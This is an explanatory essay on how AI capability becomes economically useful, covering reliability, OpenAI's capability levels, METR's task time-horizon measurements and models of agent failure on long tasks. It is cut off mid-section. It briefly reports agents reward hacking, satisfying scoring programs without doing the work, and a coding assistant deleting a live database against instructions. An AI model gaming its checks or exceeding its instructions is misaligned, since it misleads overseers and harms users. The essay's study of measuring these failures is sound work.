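# How AI capability becomes economically and scientifically useful

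## What lies between a capable AI model and a useful one?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text, code or other output on request. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are the best-known products that run on them. Developers mostly compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and benchmark scores have risen very fast. It is much less clear what the models have done for the people and firms who use them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) finds the existing evidence close to contradictory: several small-scale studies show that AI raises productivity, a few show that it doesn't, and the figures for whole economies show fairly small effects. Forecasts differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.9–1.6%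 to GDP in total over a decade, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it could allow growth of 10–20% every year.

Some of that disagreement is about how good the models will get, but much of the rest is about what has to happen after a model gets good at something, where "useful" can mean several different things.

### The example of a contract summary

Suppose a manager at a small firm receives a 30-page supply contract and wants a one-page summary of the price, how long the contract lasts, how it renews, and who pays if a delivery fails. Writing it herself takes an hour, while a chatbot returns a page in under a minute.

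*Capability* is what a model can do at least some of the time, with good prompting and the right tools. If the manager asks for a summary five times and one has everything right, the model has the capability.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds at a given kind of task, both across different examples and on repeated attempts at the same one. Suppose an AI model summarizes contracts correctly nine times out of ten, but the tenth summary leaves out a clause that renews the contract automatically for two years. Nothing in the tenth summary shows that it is wrong, so the user has to check all ten.

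*Usefulness* is whether she ends up better off with the model than without it, once she counts the time she spends checking and the damage from errors that slip past her. A capable and fairly reliable model can still fail here. To be sure that nothing is missing from the summary she has to read the contract, and reading the contract was most of the hour. (If the model puts a clause number beside each statement, she can catch *wrong* statements quickly. Missing ones are as hard to find as before.)

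*Adoption* is how many people use a tool, and for how much of their work. People can adopt a tool that does little for them or ignore one that would help a lot. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. Even if the summary saves the manager 40 minutes, her firm's labour productivity rises only if she uses that time to produce something the firm can sell, or works less for the same output. If the contract still waits a week for a director's signature, the firm may sign no more contracts than before.

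Many people can use an AI tool without much effect on national productivity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites a figure of 40% of US adults using generative AI, alongside an estimate that it accounts for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours and raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The productivity range is a quarter of the range for hours, so the estimate amounts to a 25% gain in the hours that involve AI and no gain elsewhere. These numbers describe an early phase of adoption, and hours of use will have grown since.

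A model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into four properties. The paper is about *agents*, which are models that work in many steps using tools, such as a code editor or a browser, with little human input. A later survey, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), phrases the properties as plain questions, which are easy to apply to the contract. Consistency is whether a second run on the same contract gives the same result. Robustness is whether the summary is still as good when the request is reworded or the contract is a poor scan. Predictability is whether the system is correct when it is confident. If the model flagged the clauses it was likely to get wrong, the manager could check only those.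 Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the system breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are. A liability cap with a missing zero, unlike a clumsy heading, could cost the firm a great deal.

For consistency of outcomes Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, a 90% success rate gives 0.64, and a coin flip gives 0. Now imagine two models that each get half of a hundred contracts right. Model A gets the same fifty right on every run, and model B flips a coin on every contract. Their benchmark averages are identical, but A scores 1 for consistency and B scores 0, and the manager would much rather have A, since she can learn which contracts to keep for herself. (A model that fails every single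 time also earns a perfect 1, so the number means little without the success rate next to it.)

Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy climbed. That result comes from two benchmarks and depends on what the reliability score includes. Two-thirds of its consistency component measures whether an agent follows the same path and uses the same resources each time, and someone who wants a correct summary has little reason to care about the path. The paper also dates from February 2026, before the strongest current models. The lag seems real for the models they tested, but it is hard to say how much of it would matter to the manager.

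### Six steps from a first success to new knowledge

Six steps separate a model that can summarise a contract from an increase in economic output or scientific knowledge.

1. The model succeeds sometimes. One correct summary in several attempts is enough.
2. It succeeds consistently at tasks of a given length. A two-page confidentiality agreement and a 300-page loan agreement are very different tests, and researchers usually express the difference as the time a skilled human would need.
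3. The work is worth delegating after checking. The manager comes out ahead on an ordinary day, which depends on the error rate, the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake.
4. The user's output rises. She gets through more contracts in a week, or handles them better, than she would have without the model. Researchers call this difference *uplift*.
5. The output of an organisation or an economy rises. This tends to come late, because firms have to rearrange their work around the tool first.
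6. The system produces new, verified knowledge. Nothing in the contract example corresponds to this, since a summary only restates what the contract contains. Here the result has to be new *and* somebody has to establish that it is right.

AI need not follow this order, which is only for ease of explanation. In fields where results are cheap to check, new knowledge can come well before any broad economic gain. A model that finds a correct proof of some mathematical statement once in a thousand attempts would be far too unreliable to summarise contracts. But if a program can check each attempt for a few cents, a mathematician can throw away the 999 failures without reading them and keep the proof. Such a task is *verifiable*, meaning that a person or program can judge the result right or wrong quickly and cheaply. The manager has no such program for her summary. Medicine mostly lacks one too,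 since finding out whether a promising drug works takes years of trials, so AI could easily produce economic gains in offices before it produces cures.

### How others have divided the path

In July 2024 OpenAI shared a five-level scale of AI capability with its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced: chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, with human-level problem-solving; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organisations, which can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI's leaders placed their own systems at the chatbot level, close to reaching the reasoner level. PYMNTS, a business news site that also relied on Bloomberg, gave stricter definitions of three levels: a reasoner solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate, an agent spends several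 days acting for a user, and an innovator develops innovations itself.

The difference between the two wordings matters. Software that books a restaurant table takes actions, but working for days on someone's behalf without going off course is much harder. Even a good search engine might count as "aiding in invention". Axios suspected that the companies were replacing one vague vocabulary with another, and pointed out that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as artificial general intelligence. Under either wording, every level describes what a system *can* do, without giving a success rate or saying who checks the work, so OpenAI could in principle declare the top level reached before any firm had become more productive.

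In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman put dates on a similar sequence. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived that year, systems that can figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027. His confidence drops with each item. His forecasts are about arrival, so one convincing example would fulfil them, even if the system failed on most other days. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Neither text makes economy-wide gains a precondition for discovery.

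OpenAI's most concrete milestones concern its own research. In late 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems for more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines an "intern" as a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

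This is a better bar than any of the five levels because it names a kind of task and a length. The length is a few days of human work, which an agent might finish in hours, so meeting the intern goal would not necessarily satisfy the several-days version of OpenAI's agent level. The definition still sets no success rate, and it allows for plenty of help. Among tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully, OpenAI found that more than half had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier graded the tasks, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. In terms of the six steps, the evidence supports consistent success at some task length and suggests that some work may be worth delegating, though an intern who needs correcting on most half-day assignments may or may not save the supervisor time. The goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, sounds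 much more ambitious. OpenAI describes it as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), but gives no task length, which makes it harder to say in advance what would count as missing the goal.

In "AI as Normal Technology", the essay behind the World Bank slides, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor treat AI like electricity or the internet and ask how such technologies spread. A reviewer on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell illustrates their three stages: building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion. Narayanan's slides divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and norms.

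They also use a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for invention, uplift studies for whether a product helps, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation. A record benchmark score therefore shows progress only at the invention stage. Narayanan gives the example of news that AI can pass the bar exam, and points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

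Someone could accept every OpenAI claim above and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the transformation will take decades. They insist on this themselves. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, attributes the slowness to barriers outside the models, which better models do not remove, and they object to readers who warmed to their view merely because a new release had disappointed them. They disagree with people who expect fast change mainly about whether better models can help overcome these barriers. If the barriers are old procurement rules and habits of work, a smarter model does not remove them, but it might help people get past them. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could speed up its own adoption by doing what skilled workers did in the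 past, working out how to use a new technology in unfamiliar settings. That argument looks stronger for learning how to use a tool than for changing a law.

### Capability overhang

Everyone in this debate agrees that people use AI for much less than it can do, but they disagree about why. OpenAI calls the gap *capability overhang*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier applied the phrase to GPT-4, meaning that nobody, including OpenAI, yet knew everything the model could do. OpenAI now uses it to mean abilities that it knows about but most customers don't use.

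OpenAI has defined this gap in two ways. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A firm could use every feature and gain nothing, which would close the gap in use but not the gap in value.

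OpenAI measured use by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before answering. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many as the median Plus user. Among people who use the paid Enterprise version in a given month, 19% have never tried data analysis, 14% have never tried reasoning and 12% have never tried search. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time.

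A serious weakness of the sevenfold figure, though, is that it compares users with other users. In almost any product, the 95th-percentile user does far more than the median user. The ratio would look the same if every subscriber were getting exactly what their work called for, and someone who pays for Plus to plan dinners has no overhang to close. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most the tools can do, but also argues that the real gap is bigger, since the figures leave out its most advanced customers. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, from the German technology site heise online, adds that the 19% may have no data to analyse, and that a count of reasoning tokens does not show that anyone became more productive. The survey comes closer to measuring value, but it relies on workers'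 own reports, and people with more to gain from AI may both use more features and save more time.

OpenAI has a financial interest in how these numbers are interpreted. *AI for self empowerment* equates seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power, which is in effect what OpenAI sells. *Ending the Capability Overhang* offers governments national programmes in education, health and disaster response. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reports that OpenAI's finance chief repeated the sevenfold figure within about a week of telling an interviewer that a stock-market listing was "a question of when". The numbers may well be accurate, but OpenAI favours the interpretation that its product is fine and its customers need to catch up, as a seller would be expected to.

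The rival explanation is that customers tried the tool, found that they had to check everything it produced, and sensibly limited it to tasks where mistakes do little harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verification, was the most common concern. They also cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, treats the same "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful agents. This is decent evidence that unreliability bothers people, but weaker evidence that it keeps them from using AI, because heavy users run into more errors and may complain about them more.

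One episode fits OpenAI's reading better. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models nearly a year after their first release, and that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 came with automatic model switching. If fear of errors had kept people away from the stronger models, a change of default should not have mattered so much. Most of those users had probably just never opened the menu to choose a model, though GPT-5 was also a new model, which makes the comparison a little less clear.

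Use can also be low for reasons unrelated to the user's skill or the model's error rate. Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who also speaks of an overhang, blames surrounding systems, economics, governance and human behaviour that are not ready for deployment at scale. Wan and colleagues tried to quantify the gap by having language models play workers using a chatbot and estimate the minutes saved at each stage of a task. On those estimates, current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of US occupations, yet for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings, actual use of Claude was low. The savings are simulated, and workers may be using another company's product, so the 79% is at best a rough guide. Apart from things a chatbot inherently can't do, such as physical work, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy and proprietary systems. For example, a manager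 who has a good model and knows how to use it may not be allowed to paste a contract into it.

Telling these explanations apart requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed, which ordinary usage data rarely allow. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which users hand over a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% in the winter of 2024–25 to 39% in August 2025. The models may have become reliable enough to trust with whole tasks, which would mean that unreliability had been limiting delegation. Or people may have learned to delegate tasks the models could already do, which would mean that the overhang was real and was shrinking with practice. Appel and colleagues offer both interpretations, add that the mix of users may also have changed, and leave the question open.

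## How long a task can AI agents complete?

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how big the tasks were. In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, popularized measuring a task's size by how long it takes a human, with the paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

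Measuring tasks by how long they take humans makes it possible to track AI progress over many years. Individual benchmarks can't show such a long trend, because models soon get nearly everything right and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates this with the two ends of METR's first chart. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, wrote complex programs in one go. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale based on how long each task takes humans.

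### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 suite (TH1.1) in January 2026. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people in the original study were paid extra for speed or success, and an attempt counted as a failure if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR excludes the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts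 as one hour long.

METR typically had about four human attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then gets the same instructions. METR runs it six times on each task, with a cap on tokens and time, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve, separately for each agent, that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

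*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. METR (2026) derives the 80% horizon from *h* and *β*, as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

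For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and *β* = 1, the curve gives a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task, 67% for a one-hour task and 80% for a half-hour task, so the agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With *β* = 0.6 the curve is flatter, and the 80% horizon drops to about 12 minutes while the 50% horizon stays at two hours.

The logistic curve summarizes how success falls as tasks get longer, but doesn't explain why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the curve as a convenient functional form, not a claim about how a model's reasoning degrades. On the same problems, a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take ranked the models in much the same order.

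### The series since GPT-4

The table gives METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1, then both 50% and 80% horizons on METR's earlier, smaller suite. The TH1.1 figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's announcement of the suite, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The 80% values for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments relaying METR's results. The 80% value for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

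| Model and release | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 95% interval | 50% and 80% horizons, older suite | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 5 min and 1 min | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 56 min (50% only) | before |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 94 min and 20 min | before |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 138 min and 25 min | before |
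| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 289 min and 27 min | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | none | after |

The last column refers to a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included an extra penalty term, so the curves were not quite the best fit to the data. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and just over an hour at 80%, and the corrected 50% figure is about a sixth lower. The "before" figures for the strongest models are therefore probably a little high, though the error is small compared with the width of the intervals.

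The 80% column rises much more slowly. In the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the older suite tripled, while the 80% horizon went from 20 minutes to 27. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". On these numbers, someone who wanted to hand over work and get it back correct most of the time would have gained very little, though the 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% ones.

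The measured growth rate of the 50% horizon depends on the start date. In March 2025, METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On TH1.1, the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but still regards the new suite as an improvement.

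### Too few long tasks

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of the harder tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and the other 26 times are estimates.

The interval for Opus 4.6 stretches from 5 hours to 66 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR said the measurement is "extremely noisy", Lee reports. Three months later METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours. With that result, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16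 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to working weeks and years, excludes models above 16 hours.

A shortage of long tasks also makes the result sensitive to cheating. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR changes the scores where necessary.

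Those decisions can change the measured horizon a great deal. Suppose an agent honestly completes 50% of its runs on ten-hour tasks and cheats its way past the scorer on another 15%. If METR counts the cheats as failures, the 50% horizon is ten hours. If it counts them as successes, and the slope *β* stays at 0.6, the horizon is about 28 hours. There is a case for either choice, because an agent that cheats has not done the task but might have been able to do it honestly, which can't be seen from a score of zero.

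The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating each task's length as exactly known. If every human time were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

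So the trend is much more certain than any single model's estimate. We can be fairly confident that horizons doubled several times between 2023 and early 2026, but claims that Opus 4.6 has a horizon of twelve hours, rather than seven or thirty, deserve little weight.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. They say in the rest of the title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

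METR's update adds tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). Citing The Information, Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

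Those two figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier series. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra in September means a doubling every four months or so. At 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the new doubling time also falls between the two that METR had found on TH1.1. (This is a loose check, since the two models faced different suites and the starting point could be anywhere from 5 hours to 66.)

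The larger worry is that it's hard to measure how long week-long tasks take people. Timing several professionals on one such project costs several weeks of pay, and METR was already relying on estimates for most of its eight-hour tasks. If experts misjudge week-long projects by a factor of two, horizons in that range will be wrong by about the same factor. If they misjudge long projects by more than short ones, the doubling time will also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler's reassuring result doesn't cover that kind of error.

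METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is striking because METR's staff design evaluations professionally and can recognize a good one. It is also harder to interpret than the second, because the staff may reject most human proposals too, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the models came to the bar. The second result at least compares models with humans on the same job, though grading philosophy is very different from running an AI laboratory.

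Both results concern what the main chart leaves out. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This training works best when a program can check each attempt. A program checks every task in TH1.1, so the chart has tracked the kind of work that is easiest to train for. Sayash Kapoor, whose view of AI as a normal technology would lead one to expect this gap, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

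### Whether equal steps are equal gains

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from how 26 AI models did on it, then plotted difficulty against human time without assuming a straight-line relationship.

Difficulty for the models barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A typical 25-minute task was hardly harder than a typical 3-minute one, so a small gain in ability was enough to move a model's time horizon across that range. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours therefore takes a much larger improvement than extending it from 3 to 30 minutes, though both are tenfold increases.

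This mostly affects how to read the chart's early years. GPT-4 sits near the bottom of the flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet just above it, so some of the apparent progress between them took little real improvement in ability. For six models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's method gave estimates substantially different from METR's, some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models. If anything, progress since early 2025 looks better by comparison.

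Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they skipped the conversion into minutes and plotted each model's estimated ability directly, the result followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR may have been charting ability quite well, with the labels in minutes being the weaker part. But the relationship may not hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could flatten again, or climb steeply, beyond the range METR had tested, and a suite with week-long tasks goes beyond that range.

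Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR itself found a low correlation for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon would not mean much for such work.

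In a February 2026 LessWrong post, Jonas Moss made two further objections. He argued that METR's data cannot distinguish between different growth trajectories and that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR says that an exponential fits models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does, and that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That comparison rules out some trajectories, but it used only the older data, and the noisiest and most interesting points came later.

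METR says that the trend in 80% horizons is very similar to the trend in 50% horizons. This does not really answer Moss, because the trend would be the same if every 80% horizon were ten times too long or too short.

The 80% horizon is fragile because, in METR's formula, it depends on the slope *β* as well as on *h*, and METR estimates the slope separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all the models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. If Opus 4.5 had the same ratio between the two as o3, its 80% horizon would be about an hour instead of 27 minutes, and the stagnation in the table would disappear. That factor of two is well short of Moss's factor of ten, but it makes the 80% column a poor basis for claiming that reliability has stalled.

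METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for similar reasons. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of six minutes if *β* is 1 and 17 seconds if *β* is 0.6.

### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

In a 50% horizon of ten hours, the ten hours are how long the task takes a person, which is a measure of its difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, partly because they can often write code in one go. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might therefore finish such a task in two hours, or fail after one. METR's chart doesn't measure how long an agent can work unsupervised, though people often read it that way.

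An agent with a ten-hour horizon can't take over a ten-hour working day either. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who has never seen the project. An employee who knows the code might finish a ten-hour METR task much faster, so the horizon covers less than ten hours of that employee's work. METR's tasks also have complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Consistent with this, OpenAI estimated internally in October 2026 that its agents succeeded without help on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours.

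A working day is rarely one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Much of an office worker's day is more like the mathematics problems, so an agent with a one-hour horizon could in principle do a good part of it. But that horizon has to be measured on similar work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so an agent that handles ten-hour programming jobs could still leave the renewal clause out of a contract summary that takes a manager one hour.

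METR finds that a 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks the agent always completes, tasks it always fails and tasks it sometimes completes. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on the older suite, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see a similar pattern across all the models. In 83% of model-task pairs, the repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each run were an independent draw at the rate the curve predicts. A second attempt at the same task will therefore usually have the same result as the first.

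## Why do AI agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A longer task has more steps, and every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes ten steps about 90% of the time but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

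By the same formula, a small improvement in reliability per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the number of steps an agent can complete with a chance *s* of success, which is ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the chance of success at each step. An agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps when *p* is 99%, and 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%. A test made of single steps would record a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, although the agent could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

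Most real tasks are more forgiving than this because some errors can be fixed. A programmer who mistypes a variable name sees the program crash and corrects the name. Suppose the agent still errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors before they do damage. Then only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes a hundred steps 82% of the time instead of 37%. If it repaired only half its errors, it would succeed 61% of the time. Repairs also take extra steps, which can go wrong, and the agent may change something that was right. How many errors it catches depends heavily on the task, since a crash is much easier to notice than a clause missing from a contract summary.

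### A half-life for agents

METR gives the length of its tasks in human working time and doesn't count steps. At Oxford, Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the idea of compounding errors over to METR's scale. He borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, which here means the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Ord's hypothesis was that an agent's hazard rate is constant: every minute of work, measured by what a human would need, carries the same risk. Success then decays with task length in the way a radioactive isotope decays with time:

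*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, or 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Every other horizon follows from *h*. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*. Setting it to 0.99 gives 0.0145*h*, about one-seventieth of the half-life. Ord worked out what this means for the calendar. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had then found, an agent can do a task of some given length with 99% reliability about four years after one could first do it half the time. (At a doubling time of four months, the wait shrinks to about two years.)

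The evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive at best. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, despite having one adjustable number instead of two. He did not compare the fits formally, but said that someone should.

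People's success rates fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard would predict. The engineers METR had timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord thought humans might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, which would be an important difference between people and agents. But he also pointed out that combining engineers of different ability could produce the same result, even if each had a constant hazard.

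### Three curves through the same point

METR's log-logistic curve, 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), assumes a different decline in success, which gives a 99% horizon of *h* × 99^(−1/*β*).

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post replying to Ord, suggests a way to explain such a curve without assuming that risk accumulates during a task. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). If we treat the agent as a player of strength *h* and the task as an opponent of strength *t*, the agent succeeds with probability *h* / (*h* + *t*), which is exactly METR's curve with *β* = 1. On this reading, a ten-hour task is harder than a one-hour task, and the agent may well be going wrong from the first step.

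In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the standard next step up from an exponential:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

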